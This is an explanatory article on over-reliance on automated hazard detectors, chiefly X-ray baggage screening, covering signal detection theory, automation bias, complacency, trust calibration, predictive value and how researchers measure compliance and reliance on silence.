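# Over-reliance on automated hazard detection in inspection and emergency work

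## What does an automated hazard detector do, and what is over-reliance on it?

An automated hazard detector analyses sensor data and raises an alarm, stays silent or makes a recommendation, leaving a person to decide what to do. Airports use such detectors to look for explosives in X-ray images of bags. Others look for guns on camera feeds, people on railway tracks or dangers inside buildings. All of them make mistakes, so the person has to judge how much weight to give each alarm and each silence. Over-reliance means giving them more weight than the detector's accuracy in that situation warrants. Under-reliance, or giving them too little weight, can do as much harm, as when an officer clears a bag that the detector correctly flagged.

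Much of the vocabulary for these failures comes from research on aircraft cockpits, process control and breast-cancer screening, and researchers do not all use the terms in the same way. Baggage screening is a convenient and timely example for clarifying them. *Knowledge, mental models, and trust regarding AI for baggage screening* (2025) reports that airports are increasingly introducing AI-based detection of prohibited items.

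### From the scanner to the decision

The scanner passes X-rays through the bag and records what comes out on the other side. According to *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats*, the screen shows density as depth of colour, with empty regions in white, dense ones dark and saturated, and regions that no X-rays penetrate in black. The system also uses the X-rays to infer an atomic number for each part of the image and sort it into one of three material categories. Most explosives fall into the category with the lowest atomic numbers, but so do food and many other ordinary items in luggage, which is one reason explosives detectors raise false alarms.

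Detection software then scores the image for signs of explosive. Signal detection theory, the standard account of yes-or-no decisions on noisy evidence, describes this step. *Detection measures for visual inspection of X-ray images of passenger baggage* (Sterchi, Hättenschwiler and Schwaninger, 2019) sets out the theory for human screeners. Bags with a bomb score higher on average than bags without one, but the two sets of scores overlap, so no threshold separates them perfectly. The designer has to choose the score above which the detector alarms. A lower threshold catches more bombs but also stops more harmless bags.

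In *Effects of false alarms and miscues of decision support systems*, Huegli, Chavaillaz and colleagues (2025) tested professional screeners with a simulated explosives detector about as accurate as machines in service. The test used 534 bag images, 64 of which contained a bomb. The table sorts those images by what the detector did.

| Outcome | What the bag contains | What the detector does | Images out of 534 |
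|---|---|---|---|
| Hit | A bomb | Alarms on it | 48 |
| Miss | A bomb | Stays silent | 16 |
| False alarm | No bomb | Alarms | 32, including any miscues |
| Correct silence | No bomb | Stays silent | 438 |
| Miscue | A gun or knife | Alarms on a different part of the image | 0, 16 or 32 of the 32 false alarms, depending on the test group |

That is a hit rate of 75% and a false alarm rate of 7%. Signal detection theory combines the two into a measure of sensitivity, d′, which describes how well the detector separates bombs from harmless contents whatever its threshold:

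d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate)

Here z converts a proportion into the matching point on a standard normal curve. For this detector d′ is 0.67 − (−1.49), or about 2.2. With the same software, lowering the threshold until 20% of harmless bags set off the alarm would raise the hit rate to about 91%. Raising the threshold until only 1% did so would cut the hit rate to about 44%. Huegli and colleagues cite hit rates of 75–90% and false alarm rates of 6–20% for current multi-view machines, and by this calculation differences in threshold alone could produce most of that spread. The calculation assumes that both sets of scores follow normal curves of equal width. Sterchi and colleagues found that human screeners' decisions do not fit that assumption, so the figures are only a guide to the shape of the trade-off.

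The person makes the final decision. In the experiment, a red frame marked the suspicious area, and the screener had 15 seconds to click "OK" or "NOT OK", a limit that many airports also apply. At a checkpoint, a screener who thinks the bag could contain a prohibited item sends it to a secondary search, where a colleague tests it for traces of explosive or opens it by hand. Some checkpoints skip the screener's decision and send every bag that triggers an alarm straight to that search.

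Miscues fit awkwardly into the four standard outcomes. If an explosives detector puts a red frame around a harmless object, that counts as a false alarm whether or not there is a knife elsewhere in the bag. But the difference matters a great deal to the screener, because the frame draws her eye away from the knife. Even if she sends the bag for a further check, a colleague who only swabs it for explosives may clear it with the knife still inside. Similarly, the simulated detector looked only for explosives, so its silence over a bag with a gun in it counted as "correct silence".

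### Compliance and reliance on silence

A person can rely on a detector's alarms, on its silence, or on both. In an experiment by the human-factors researcher Joachim Meyer, students sorted items in a simulated production task with the help of an on-off warning indicator (*Effects of warning validity and proximity on responses to warnings*, 2001). They partly adjusted to how valid the warnings were but kept responding to non-valid warnings until the end. The results suggested that reliance on alarms and reliance on silence are separate dimensions of how people use warnings. *Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings* (Meyer, 2004) developed this distinction into a general analysis.

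Compliance means acting on an alarm or recommendation. Reliance, in Meyer's narrow sense, means treating the absence of an alarm as evidence that there is no hazard, and acting on that. Everyday English uses "reliance" for both, so "reliance on silence" is a safer name for the second. Alberdi, Strigini and colleagues (2009), in *Why are people's decisions sometimes worse with computer support?*, add that the person must hold back because the detector is silent, not merely while it is silent. If the detector marks nothing in a bag, and a screener searches all of it, finds nothing and clears it, the screener has not relied on the silence, although an observer would see the same click from a screener who had.

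During the same shift, a person can rely too little on a detector's alarms and too much on the lack of an alarm. Suppose a baggage screener uses a detector with a low threshold. It frames many harmless bags, so after a while she clears framed bags with a glance, including the one that needs a search. Researchers call this the "cry wolf" effect. The low threshold also means that the detector seldom misses a bomb, so she learns that unframed bags are nearly always clean and stops looking at them properly. A single score for how much she "relies on the system" would average the two faults and might suggest that her reliance is appropriate.

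Both habits begin as sensible learning and become faults when a screener takes them too far. In the experiment by Huegli and colleagues, the detector was right in 48 of the 80 cases where it raised an alarm and 438 of the 454 where it did not, so screeners had good reason to treat the two differently.

### Automation bias and complacency

"Automation bias" is one of several labels researchers use for over-reliance on decision aids. It refers to the way an automated aid tilts a person's judgement towards whatever the aid indicates. As Alberdi and colleagues recount, Kathleen Mosier and her co-workers introduced the phrase when they studied pilots in a simulated flight, and her collaborator Linda Skitka then repeated the findings with students. In *Automation*, a final report to NASA on the joint research programme, Skitka divides the resulting errors into two types. In an omission error, a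 person fails to notice a problem because the aid did not detect it. In a commission error, a person follows an automated directive or warning without checking it against other available information, or despite contradictory information.

Alberdi and colleagues point out that these types match Meyer's distinction. Undue reliance on the detector's silence produces omission errors, and undue compliance with its alarms produces commission errors. At the checkpoint, an omission error lets an unframed bomb through, while a commission error usually causes a delay because a harmless bag is searched. The omission error is far more serious there, but elsewhere a commission error can be worse, as when a false alarm makes a pilot shut down a working engine.

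People also miss hazards without any aid, so an omission error can be attributed to the detector only if the person would have caught the hazard without it. Skitka tested this with 80 undergraduates, who each flew eight simulated flights, steering a symbol with a joystick while watching gauges and a map. Half had an automated monitoring aid that announced events and recommended a response. The aid failed to announce six of 100 events. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of those six, while students without it missed 0.18. Ordinary inattention is unlikely to explain a gap that large. However, the task was unfamiliar to the students, so the study doesn't show how large the gap would be among trained staff.

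"Complacency" means reduced checking of the automation or the raw data, which comes before the error. A complacent screener can go a whole career without an omission error if the detector never misses a bomb. Researchers have not agreed on a definition beyond that, and some dislike the word. Alberdi and colleagues cite Neville Moray's objection that it blames operators when the fault often lies in the tool. They also cite Christopher Wickens and Stephen Dixon, who argue that busy operators know the aid is unreliable and choose to rely on it anyway, to save their attention for other work.

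Huegli and colleagues claim that screeners cannot become complacent when only 48 of 80 alarms are right. That is plausible for alarms, but screeners could still come to rely too much on the absence of an alarm, which was right far more often. The data are somewhat reassuring on this point. Even the weakest test group found 90% of the bombs, so its screeners must have caught at least 60% of those the detector missed, and they were evidently still searching bags that raised no alarm. But 12% of the images contained a bomb, and a screener at a real checkpoint has much less reason to expect one.

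Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, reviewed the experiments on complacency and automation bias, which researchers had mostly studied separately. They found that complacency appears when people have several tasks at once and manual work competes with the automated task for their attention. They concluded that the two overlap and that attention is central to both. On this view, a screener who barely scans an unframed bag and one who accepts a red frame without examining what is inside it both fail in much the same way to look at evidence available to them.

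Not everyone has merged automation bias and complacency. Wickens, Clegg and colleagues, in *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*, tie automation bias to incorrect advice and complacency to missing advice. If a detector fails to frame a bomb and the bomb gets through, the miss therefore counts as automation bias in Skitka's scheme and as complacency in theirs. It is better to compare studies by the errors the researchers counted than by the labels they used.

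### Trust as an attitude, reliance as behaviour

Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in automation*, the standard review of the subject, distinguish trust, which is an attitude, from reliance, which is a behaviour. They define trust as the expectation that an agent, human or automated, will help someone reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and they have something to lose. Beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to actions if circumstances allow. Workload, lack of time, the effort involved and confidence in one's own skill can all stop people from relying on automation in line with their trust in it. A screener may distrust the detector and still follow it because the queue is long, so excessive trust does not fully explain over-reliance.

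Lee and See use "calibration" for the match between a person's trust and what the automation can do. Overtrust exceeds the automation's capabilities. Their example is the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, whose crew let it drift off course for 24 hours after an automated navigation system malfunctioned. Distrust falls short of those capabilities, as when paper-mill operators rejected automated controllers and lost the benefit of them. Calibration also has to be specific to what the machine detects. A screener may be right to trust an explosives detector on explosives, but if she searches less carefully for knives because it hasn't raised an alarm, she is over-relying on it, however accurate it is.

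People's stated trust in a detector can differ from how much they rely on it, so low reported trust does not protect against over-reliance. When Huegli and colleagues asked screeners to rate their trust on a 7-point scale, the average was about 3 in all three test groups, yet the group whose false alarms were all miscues complied with them less than the other groups did. The mismatch was clearer among Skitka's students, who underestimated the aid but still relied on it too much. They guessed that it announced about 81% of events, when it actually announced 94%, yet they missed events because they left the monitoring to it.

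### When following a wrong detector is reasonable

Over-reliance is hard to define mainly because an error does not prove it. A detector that is right 99 times in 100 will mislead anyone who follows it the hundredth time, and Cancro, Pan and Foulds (2022) observe in *Tell Me Something That Will Help Me Trust You* that knowing its overall accuracy does not help a person tell whether the current case is the exception. Counting every wrong alarm that someone follows as over-reliance judges them by what they learned afterwards. The fair test is whether following the detector was reasonable given what they could have known at the time: how accurate it generally is, what else they could see, how hard it would have been to check, and how serious a mistake would have been. By the same test, someone who clears bags the detector has not marked without looking at them over-relies on it every time, even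 when the bag is harmless.

Alberdi and colleagues use the term "normative reliance" for dependence that a rational decision-maker would accept. If a tool is sensitive and most of its prompts are spurious, people correctly learn that no prompt probably means no target, and they search less. Occasionally the tool misses a target and they miss it too, but they may still miss fewer targets overall than they would alone. Some errors resemble over-reliance but involve no dependence on the tool. A screener who spends most of her 15 seconds establishing that a red frame surrounds something harmless may run out of time before she reaches the knife, even though she never believed the alarm. In their research on mammography, Alberdi and colleagues found that computer prompts increased some readers' errors even where the readers reported mistrusting the tool. A manager who responded to such cases by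 telling staff to be more sceptical would not be addressing the cause of the errors.

Following a false alarm can be reasonable. Suppose a red frame surrounds a dense block wedged under a laptop charger. The screener cannot tell what the block is and her time is nearly up, so she clicks "NOT OK". A colleague opens the bag and finds cheese. The screener had no evidence against the alarm, and her mistake delayed a passenger, while the opposite mistake could have put a bomb on an aircraft. Huegli and colleagues go further and recommend instructing screeners to send every alarmed bag to secondary search, even though their participants recognised many of the false alarms. Under that rule, screeners are meant to comply with every alarm, and it would be odd to call this over-reliance unless false alarms became so frequent that the searches could not keep up.

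In Skitka's experiment, students relied on a monitoring aid even when doing so was unreasonable. On six further events, the aid recommended an action that the gauges or the map contradicted. Skitka had told the students that the aid could be wrong and that the other instruments were always accurate, and all of them remembered that the instruments were accurate. The correct instrument was on the same screen. The students still followed the aid on an average of 3.92 of the six events; 23% followed it all six times, and only one student never did.

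Students with the aid steered no better than students without it, so any attention they saved by not checking the gauges did not improve their steering. This result gives little support to a defence that could be borrowed from Wickens and Dixon, that skipping the check was reasonable because steering was demanding, the aid was usually right, and skipping saved effort. Students with the aid did respond correctly to more events overall, 88.67 out of 100 against 83.68, because the aid helped on the many occasions when it was right. They would have done better still if they had also glanced at the gauges.

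## When is it right to follow an imperfect detector?

When a red frame appears, the screener needs to know how likely it is that the bag contains a bomb. She cannot work this out from the detector's hit rate alone, because the share of alarms that turn out to be bombs also depends heavily on how rare bombs are. The probability that an alarm is true is its predictive value. The predictive value of a silence is the probability that a bag with no alarm contains no bomb. Once she knows both values and roughly how bad each kind of mistake is, she can work out whether following the detector is likely to be the better choice.

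### From hit rate to predictive value

Bayes' rule does the conversion. True alarms make up a share of all cases equal to the prevalence times the hit rate. False alarms make up a share equal to the proportion of harmless cases times the false alarm rate. The predictive value of an alarm is the true alarms as a fraction of all alarms:

P(hazard | alarm) = (prevalence × hit rate) / (prevalence × hit rate + (1 − prevalence) × false alarm rate)

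The predictive value of a silence is, in the same way, the correct silences as a fraction of all silences:

P(no hazard | silence) = ((1 − prevalence) × (1 − false alarm rate)) / ((1 − prevalence) × (1 − false alarm rate) + prevalence × (1 − hit rate))

The simulated explosives detector in the baggage experiment had a 75% hit rate and a 7% false alarm rate. The table shows how it would perform on 100,000 bags at the experiment's prevalence of 12%, and on 100,000 bags at a prevalence of 0.1%, which is still far higher than at any real checkpoint.

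| Per 100,000 bags | 12% prevalence | 0.1% prevalence |
|---|---|---|
| Bags with a bomb | 12,000 | 100 |
| True alarms | 9,000 | 75 |
| False alarms | 6,160 | 6,993 |
| Share of alarms that are true | 59% | 1% |
| Missed bombs | 3,000 | 25 |
| Correct silences | 81,840 | 92,907 |
| Share of silences that are correct | 96.5% | 99.97% |

The detector is the same in both columns. In both cases, an alarm multiplies the odds of a bomb by the hit rate divided by the false alarm rate, here 0.75/0.07, or about 10.7. At 12% prevalence, the odds start at 3 to 22 and rise to roughly 3 to 2 in favour of a bomb. At 0.1%, they start at 1 to 999 and rise to 1 to 93, so a bomb is still unlikely after an alarm.

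A detector's silence is weaker evidence of safety than its predictive value suggests. When this detector stays silent, the bag is harmless 99.97% of the time, but an unplugged detector would achieve 99.9% at the same prevalence because nearly every bag is harmless. The working detector's silence divides the odds of a bomb by 3.7, from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 3,700.

Conditions in laboratory studies tend to be close to those in the left-hand column. In *Navigating Imperfect Automation*, a dissertation on how people use imperfect alarms, Schuler (2024) notes that hazards are usually rare in the real world and that experimenters make them more frequent. They have little choice, because a volunteer who sees one bomb in a thousand images provides almost no data on bombs. As a result, a sensible level of compliance in the laboratory may be far too high or too low at work, depending on how much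 harm misses and false alarms cause.

People are also bad at this arithmetic when they get the numbers as probabilities. Schuler describes an experiment by Ulrich Hoffrage and Gerd Gigerenzer in which 48 physicians tried to work out the predictive value of a positive test for four diseases. They reached the right answer in 10% of cases when given probabilities, and in only 46% when given counts of patients, as in the table above.

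### Adding the costs

A 1% chance of a bomb can still be a good reason to open a bag. If the detector's output is all a person has to go on, acting on an alarm pays when

P(hazard | alarm) × cost of a miss > P(no hazard | alarm) × cost of a needless response

At 0.1% prevalence, 6,993 alarms are false for every 75 that are true, so searching after an alarm is justified only if a miss is at least about 93 times as bad as a needless search. At 12% prevalence, a miss need only be about 0.7 times as bad, so nearly any reason to look for bombs would justify the search.

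The same comparison works for bags that raise no alarm. At 0.1% prevalence, the detector is correctly silent on 92,907 bags and misses 25 bombs, so searching a bag that raised no alarm is worthwhile once a miss is more than about 3,700 times as bad as a search. The detector should change what a sensible screener does only if that ratio is between 93 and 3,700. Below 93, she should let every bag through, including those that raised an alarm. Above 3,700, she should search every bag, even though the detector's silence is nearly always correct.

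The predictive value an alarm needs depends on the response. Looking at a camera feed takes only three seconds, so a gun alarm with a predictive value of 1% easily justifies it. Evacuating a school is much more disruptive, so it needs a higher predictive value. Often the best response to a weak alarm is a quick check that raises or lowers the probability of a real hazard before anyone does something more disruptive. It also matters whether the response works. If a secondary search finds only half of the bombs, it prevents only half of the harm, and the required ratio at 0.1% prevalence doubles to about 186.

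Under this rule, if every alarm looks alike and the operator has no other information, the best policy is to act on all of them or none of them. Many people instead respond to alarms about as often as the alarms are true, which psychologists call probability matching. In Schuler's example, an operator who knows that 70% of alarms are true complies with about 70% of them. If he picks which ones at random, he will be right 58% of the time (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3), whereas complying every time would make him right 70% of the time. In a 1995 experiment by James Bliss and colleagues, which Schuler also recounts, just under 10% of participants settled on always or never responding. They mostly chose sensibly, ignoring alarms that were 25% reliable and obeying alarms that were 75% reliable.

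### Why hazard detectors have low thresholds

How bad each kind of error is also explains where designers put the alarm threshold. *Calculating Optimal d’ for Aided Conditions*, a mathematical supplement to a study of aided decisions, gives the best threshold when both kinds of error are equally bad. The detector should alarm when its score is at least (1 − prevalence)/prevalence times as likely for a hazard as for a harmless case. At 0.1% prevalence, that ratio is 999. The example detector, with a d′ of about 2.15, would then almost never alarm. It would make very few errors in total but would be useless, because it would catch fewer than 2% of the bombs.

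Nobody builds a bomb detector that way, because missing a bomb is much worse than searching a suitcase. If a miss is k times as bad as a false alarm, the required ratio falls to 999/k, which lowers the threshold. The example detector's 7% false alarm rate corresponds to a required ratio of about 2.4. At 0.1% prevalence, that setting is best if a miss is about 420 times as bad as a false alarm. This figure is higher than the earlier 93 because the 93 applies to the average alarm. An alarm that barely clears the threshold is less likely to be true than the average one, so a miss must be worse, relative to a false alarm, to justify raising that alarm.

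This reasoning treats the detector as if it worked alone. Sorkin and Woods (1985), in *Systems with Human Monitors*, pointed out that designers usually do the same, choosing the threshold that gives the automated monitor its best balance of detections and false alarms. They modelled the person and the machine together and found that this threshold does not give the best performance for the pair. A person can dismiss some of the false alarms, which is a reason to set the threshold lower than the machine would need by itself. But each alarm takes time to examine, and a person who has too many to examine properly can no longer filter out the false ones well. Frequent false alarms also change how people respond to later alarms. Sorkin and Woods concluded that designers could gain a lot by setting the threshold to suit the operator's workload, so no single setting will suit both a quiet checkpoint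 and a busy one.

### Combining the detector's evidence with one's own

So far the person has had only the alarm to go on. Usually she can see the image too, and has to decide how much weight to give the detector against her own eyes. The less accurate of the two is still evidence, so the common answer, to go with whichever is more accurate, is too crude as a definition of proper use. Schuler cites a definition along these lines, under which it is inappropriate to distrust automation that is more accurate than the operator or to trust automation that is less accurate.

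If the person and the detector make independent errors, and each piece of evidence gets a weight in proportion to how good it is, then

combined d′ = √(d′person² + d′detector²)

Suppose the screener has a d′ of 2.0 on her own. With a detector at 2.15, she could reach 2.9. Even a poor detector with a d′ of 1.0 would raise her d′ to 2.2.

Independence is a strong assumption here. It means that, among bags that contain a bomb, the ones the detector finds hard are no harder than the rest for the screener. In practice both work from the same X-ray image, and if a dense object covers the bomb, both have trouble seeing it. When the errors have a correlation of r, the formula becomes

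combined d′ = √((d′person² + d′detector² − 2r × d′person × d′detector) / (1 − r²))

With a correlation of 0.5, the pair can reach at most 2.4. At a correlation of about 0.93, the screener's opinion would add nothing to this detector's result. A second opinion helps most when it draws on different evidence, as when a colleague swabs the bag for traces of explosive.

With an ordinary alarm, the screener and detector cannot reach even 2.9. The formula assumes that the detector passes on its full score, but a red frame looks the same whether the score barely crossed the threshold or far exceeded it. *Calculating Optimal d’ for Aided Conditions* includes an approximation by Joachim Meyer and J. K. Kuchar for detectors that give only a yes-or-no output, assuming the threshold is the best one for the pair. For this screener and detector, it gives 2.7. The next table shows the share of bombs caught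 at each d′ if 7% of harmless bags are searched.

| Who decides | d′ | Bombs caught |
|---|---|---|
| Screener alone | 2.0 | 70% |
| Detector alone | 2.15 | 75% |
| Both, full score, errors correlated at 0.5 | 2.4 | 82% |
| Both, yes-or-no alarm, independent errors | 2.7 | 89% |
| Both, full score, independent errors | 2.9 | 93% |

To get the most from a yes-or-no alarm, the screener should send a bag to be searched on slight suspicion after an alarm, but require stronger signs when the alarm is silent. This is the contingent criterion model of D. E. Robinson and Robert Sorkin, and the predictive values determine how much she should ideally adjust the evidence she requires.

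Suppose that without the detector our screener catches 84% of bombs and stops 16% of harmless bags. If she adjusts perfectly to the example detector, and their errors are independent, she will catch 99% of the bombs it frames and 63% of the bombs it misses. Overall, she will catch 90% of bombs and stop only 9% of harmless bags. But she will miss 37% of the bombs the detector misses, when on her own she would have missed 16% of them. An experimenter who looked only at those bombs would see her error rate more than double and might well diagnose over-reliance, even though she was using the detector as well as anyone could.

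### How far people fall short

Megan Bartlett and Jason McCarley measured how close people come to this standard in *Benchmarking Aided Decision Making in a Signal Detection Task* (2017). Across three experiments, 113 people judged whether images of random dots were mostly orange or mostly blue, a hard task because the split was 52% to 48%. In half of the main trials, an automated aid gave its verdict first. The aid had a d′ of 3 and was right 93% of the time, and the researchers told participants this. Participants also learned after every trial whether they had been right.

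The aid helped, but much less than it could have. Across the pooled experiments, it raised participants' d′ by 0.54. Their aided d′ was still 1.00 below the best combination of their own judgment and the aid's, 0.69 below the best use of a yes-or-no verdict from the aid, and 0.29 below what they would have scored by leaving every decision to whichever was better, themselves or the aid. They were right about 84% of the time alone and 90% with the aid, and copying the aid on every trial would have given 93%.

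Participants leaned towards the colour the aid indicated, but on average they shifted only about half as far as they should have, which is under-reliance. In two of the experiments the aid also reported how strong its evidence was. This should have let participants spot its less certain verdicts, but they did no better than those who saw only the verdict. Winning or losing five points on each trial made no clear difference either. Bartlett and McCarley (2019), in *No Effect of Cue Format on Automation Dependence*, then found that performance was much the same whether the aid's confidence was presented as a raw value, a likelihood ratio, a rating, a verbal phrase or a phrase with a visual display.

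It is less clear what individual participants were doing. Two models fitted the 2017 data almost equally well. In the first, everyone adjusts too little. In the second, people who disagree with the aid defer to it some fixed share of the time, and that share varies from person to person, from never to always. Bartlett and McCarley favour the first model because it seems implausible that people would have no shared tendency at all. That is reasonable, but the statistics do not settle it. If the second model is right, the average looks like under-reliance even though some people followed the aid nearly every time.

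It is also uncertain how much of this carries over to hazard detection. The participants did one short task with no other demands on their attention, both colours mattered equally, and the evidence was in front of them. Skitka's students, who followed an aid even when accurate gauges contradicted it, were busy steering and had to look away to check the gauges. People may give an aid too little weight when looking for themselves is easy and too much when it takes effort. However, *Measuring the Efficiency of Automation-Aided Performance in a Simulated Baggage Screening Task* replicated the basic finding with simulated security images, so it is not limited to coloured dots.

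The shortfall also depends on how reliable the aid is. Schuler reports a later experiment in which Bartlett and McCarley used aids that were 60% to 96% reliable. People came closer to the ideal with the weaker aids, apparently because they prefer to discount any aid that makes mistakes, and a poor aid should be discounted. Discounting a good aid in the same way wastes much of its benefit.

Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Decision-making efficiency with aided information*, studied speed as well as accuracy. In each of two experiments, 36 students sorted shapes into circles and ellipses as quickly as they could, with advice from an aid that was right 82% of the time, advice from one that was right 50% of the time, or no advice. The second aid was no better than a coin toss, so the students should have ignored it. The researchers compared the whole spread of response times with and without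 advice to see whether the aid made people process the shapes more or less efficiently.

Correct advice did not improve overall efficiency in either experiment. In the first, where students worked with one aid at a time, wrong advice reduced efficiency only for easy shapes. In the second, where the aids alternated at random, wrong advice slowed students down on both easy and difficult shapes, although the better aid made them more accurate on difficult ones. In both experiments, students answered more slowly with the coin-toss aid than with no aid, even though its advice deserved no weight.

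In the first experiment, Zhang and colleagues left out four of the 36 students because those students got fewer than half of the difficult shapes right when the 82% aid was wrong. The researchers took this as a sign that the students were not engaging with the task. That may be so, but people who followed the aid too readily would also score this way. The remaining results therefore probably understate how much harm the aid's wrong advice did.

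### Is an aid below 70% worse than none?

Designers can find a simple cut-off in the literature. In 2007 Christopher Wickens and Stephen Dixon combined 35 results from experiments that compared people with and without an imperfect aid. According to Schuler's summary, performance fell as the aid became less reliable, and when the aid was correct less than about 70% of the time, people did worse with it than without it. Zhang and colleagues cite a threshold between 70% and 75%.

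The threshold is less certain than its popularity suggests. In *Separation Management*, written for the US Federal Aviation Administration, Rein, Masalonis and colleagues (2012) repeated the analysis with a more formal method, using 12 studies. Their best estimate was 65%, close to the original, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 39% to 72%, so an aid that is right 60% of the time could be above or below the threshold. According to Schuler, reliability also explained only 41% of the variation in Wickens and Dixon's data, so whether an aid helps also depends heavily on other factors.

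In theory, the threshold should not exist. Someone who weighs evidence perfectly can give a bad aid little or no weight, so their d′ with the aid never falls below their d′ without it. If people do worse with a 60% aid, it must be because they give it too much weight or because it takes time and attention they needed for the task. The 70% figure describes how volunteers performed with particular aids in particular experiments, and different training or a less crowded screen could change it.

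A percentage correct also depends on what one counts. Rein and colleagues found this with the Conflict Probe, software that warns air traffic controllers of aircraft that may come too close to each other up to 20 minutes later. Its reliability was above the confidence interval when they gave it credit for correctly staying silent about a large set of aircraft pairs that were never going to conflict, and below the interval when they gave it no credit for silences. The software could therefore pass or fail the 70% rule depending on the count, and the rule gives no basis for choosing between them. They tried predictive value as an alternative but could not find a cut-off for that either, because the 12 studies varied too much.

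When hazards are rare, the percentage of correct answers becomes misleading. At 0.1% prevalence, the example detector is right about 93% of the time, while a device that never alarms is right 99.9% of the time. A detector that catches 99% of bombs but alarms on 35% of harmless bags would be right only 65% of the time, so by the 70% rule an airport would be better off without it. Yet its d′ is about 2.7, well above the example detector's 2.15, and it misses a bomb in only one of every 65,000 bags it clears, compared with one miss in every 3,700 for the example detector. The airport would have to search about 35,000 harmless bags in every 100,000, and whether that is worth doing depends on how much time and money each search takes and how much harm a bomb would do.

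## How is over-reliance measured?

Researchers measure over-reliance by comparing many decisions that people make with and without a detector, and by controlling when the detector errs. A single decision rarely reveals over-reliance, because a screener who searches an unflagged bag and finds nothing makes the same click as one who never looked.

### The standard experiment

*Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation* (Wiczorek and Meyer, 2019) used a mostly typical design. Eighty students at Tel Aviv University acted as quality inspectors and judged whether a product was faulty from the length of vertical bars in a picture. Later in the session, a simulated detector added a red or green cue below each picture.

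The researchers drew the bar lengths from two overlapping distributions, one for intact products and one for faulty ones, so they knew the right answer for every picture, which they needed to tell good cues from bad ones. Benk and Sokol (2026), in *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, object that researchers now apply the approach to decisions with no fixed right answer. Their example is a hiker who follows correct advice about which path is shorter, finds no shelter on it when a storm breaks, and gets hurt. The objection has little force for baggage screening, where a bag either contains a bomb or does not, but more for choosing a way out of a burning building.

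Researchers script the detector's errors, deciding in advance how often it will be wrong, because a real detector does not fail on demand. In Wiczorek and Meyer's experiment, half of the students worked with a detector whose red and green cues were each right 90% of the time, and half with one whose cues were each right 70% of the time. They had adjusted the pictures beforehand, using five volunteers, so that the students' own sensitivity would fall between that of the two detectors. A script also lets researchers choose the kind of error. In *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?*, the warning system's only errors in the first experiment were missed hazards, and the second experiment added false alarms. However, real detectors tend to fail on particular kinds of object, and users can't learn such a pattern if the scripted errors are random.

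The students then practiced by judging 60 pictures alone, with feedback after each one on whether they were right. Before the main test with the detector, they practiced on another 80 pictures with it, again with feedback. Practice steadies people's own skill and lets them learn how accurate the detector is. Without it, the researchers could not tell whether students who followed the detector too often had ignored its errors or never had a chance to learn about them.

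Between the two rounds of practice, the students judged 60 pictures without the detector. This block is the control, which shows what they would have done on their own. *A Compliance–Reactance Framework for Evaluating Human-Robot Interaction* uses such a comparison to define compliance: people comply with a warning system only if they are more likely to take a necessary action with it than without it. Testing the same people in both conditions rules out differences in talent, but everyone in this experiment worked without the detector first, so fatigue or extra practice could have affected the comparison. Other researchers avoid that problem by giving a separate group no detector.

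Students in Wiczorek and Meyer's study encountered detector errors constantly. To study complacency, researchers instead let the detector work well for a long stretch before it fails. That first failure resembles the accident they worry about, because the operator has had no recent reason to check. But it yields only one observation per person, since anyone who notices the failure will be on guard afterwards. A compromise is to include several rare failures, as Skitka did with six unannounced events per student.

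### Agreement is not dependence

The two simplest measures are the compliance rate, which is the share of alarms after which a person acts, and the reliance rate, which is the share of cases without an alarm in which the person does nothing. Chavaillaz, Schwaninger and colleagues (2019), in *Expertise, Automation and Trust in X-Ray Screening of Cabin Baggage*, calculated both for certified screeners and students who searched 265 X-ray images for guns and knives. Half of each group could use a detector that was right 75% of the time. It always raised an alarm when a weapon was present, but it sometimes framed the wrong object and raised some false alarms.

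The screeners had a compliance rate of 76% and a reliance rate of 96%, compared with 58% and 88% for the students. Chavaillaz and colleagues suggest that the screeners followed the detector more because they were better at judging its accuracy. But a screener who finds a gun without the detector's help is also counted as complying with the alarm. The reliance rates have the same problem. Every bag without an alarm was harmless, so anyone who searched well would clear most of them without help. Based on the sensitivity and response bias reported for the groups without a detector, unaided screeners cleared about 94% of harmless bags and unaided students about 89%. The aided groups' reliance rates were almost the same, so they may reflect only the participants' own searching.

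Wiczorek and Meyer avoid this trap by measuring how far each person moves from her own unaided baseline. They split people's hits and false alarms by what the detector indicated, then calculate how much evidence people seemed to require before they called a product faulty:

c = −½ × [z(hit rate) + z(false alarm rate)]

A higher c means more reluctance to report a fault. Compliance is the drop in c after a red cue, and reliance on silence is the rise in c after a green one:

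compliance = c(unaided) − c(after an alarm)

reliance on silence = c(after a silence) − c(unaided)

The next table gives the results. Working alone, the students had a d′ of about 1.8. The "ideal shift" column is calculated from the combination rule in the previous section, assuming that the detector's errors were independent of the students' and that the students had no bias of their own.

| Detector | Feedback in the main test | Compliance | Reliance on silence | Ideal shift | d′ with the detector |
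|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cues right 90% of the time (d′ 2.6) | Yes | 1.1 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 2.5 |
| Cues right 90% of the time (d′ 2.6) | No | 0.8 | 0.6 | 1.2 | 2.0 |
| Cues right 70% of the time (d′ 1.05) | Yes | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.6 |
| Cues right 70% of the time (d′ 1.05) | No | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 1.6 |

Wiczorek and Meyer conclude that students used the good detector too little and the poor one too much. The first claim holds for students who got no feedback, but the second is doubtful. Students did perform worse with the poor detector than alone, but on average they gave it about the weight it deserved. If they had also kept judging the bars as well as before, their d′ should have risen to about 2.0, but it fell to 1.6. Perhaps they looked less carefully once a cue was on the screen, or some gave the cue far too much weight and others hardly any, which an average would hide.

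### Splitting the misses

In safety work the errors that matter most are missed hazards, and a total can conceal what the detector did to them. Take an invented group of inspectors who miss 20% of hazards when they work alone. With a detector, they miss 5% of the hazards it marks and 35% of those it does not. If h is the share of hazards that the detector marks, then

total missed = h × 5% + (1 − h) × 35%

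| Hazards the detector marks | Marked but still missed | Unmarked and missed | Total missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 4.5% | 3.5% | 8% |
| 75% | 3.75% | 8.75% | 12.5% |
| 50% | 2.5% | 17.5% | 20% |
| 25% | 1.25% | 26.25% | 27.5% |

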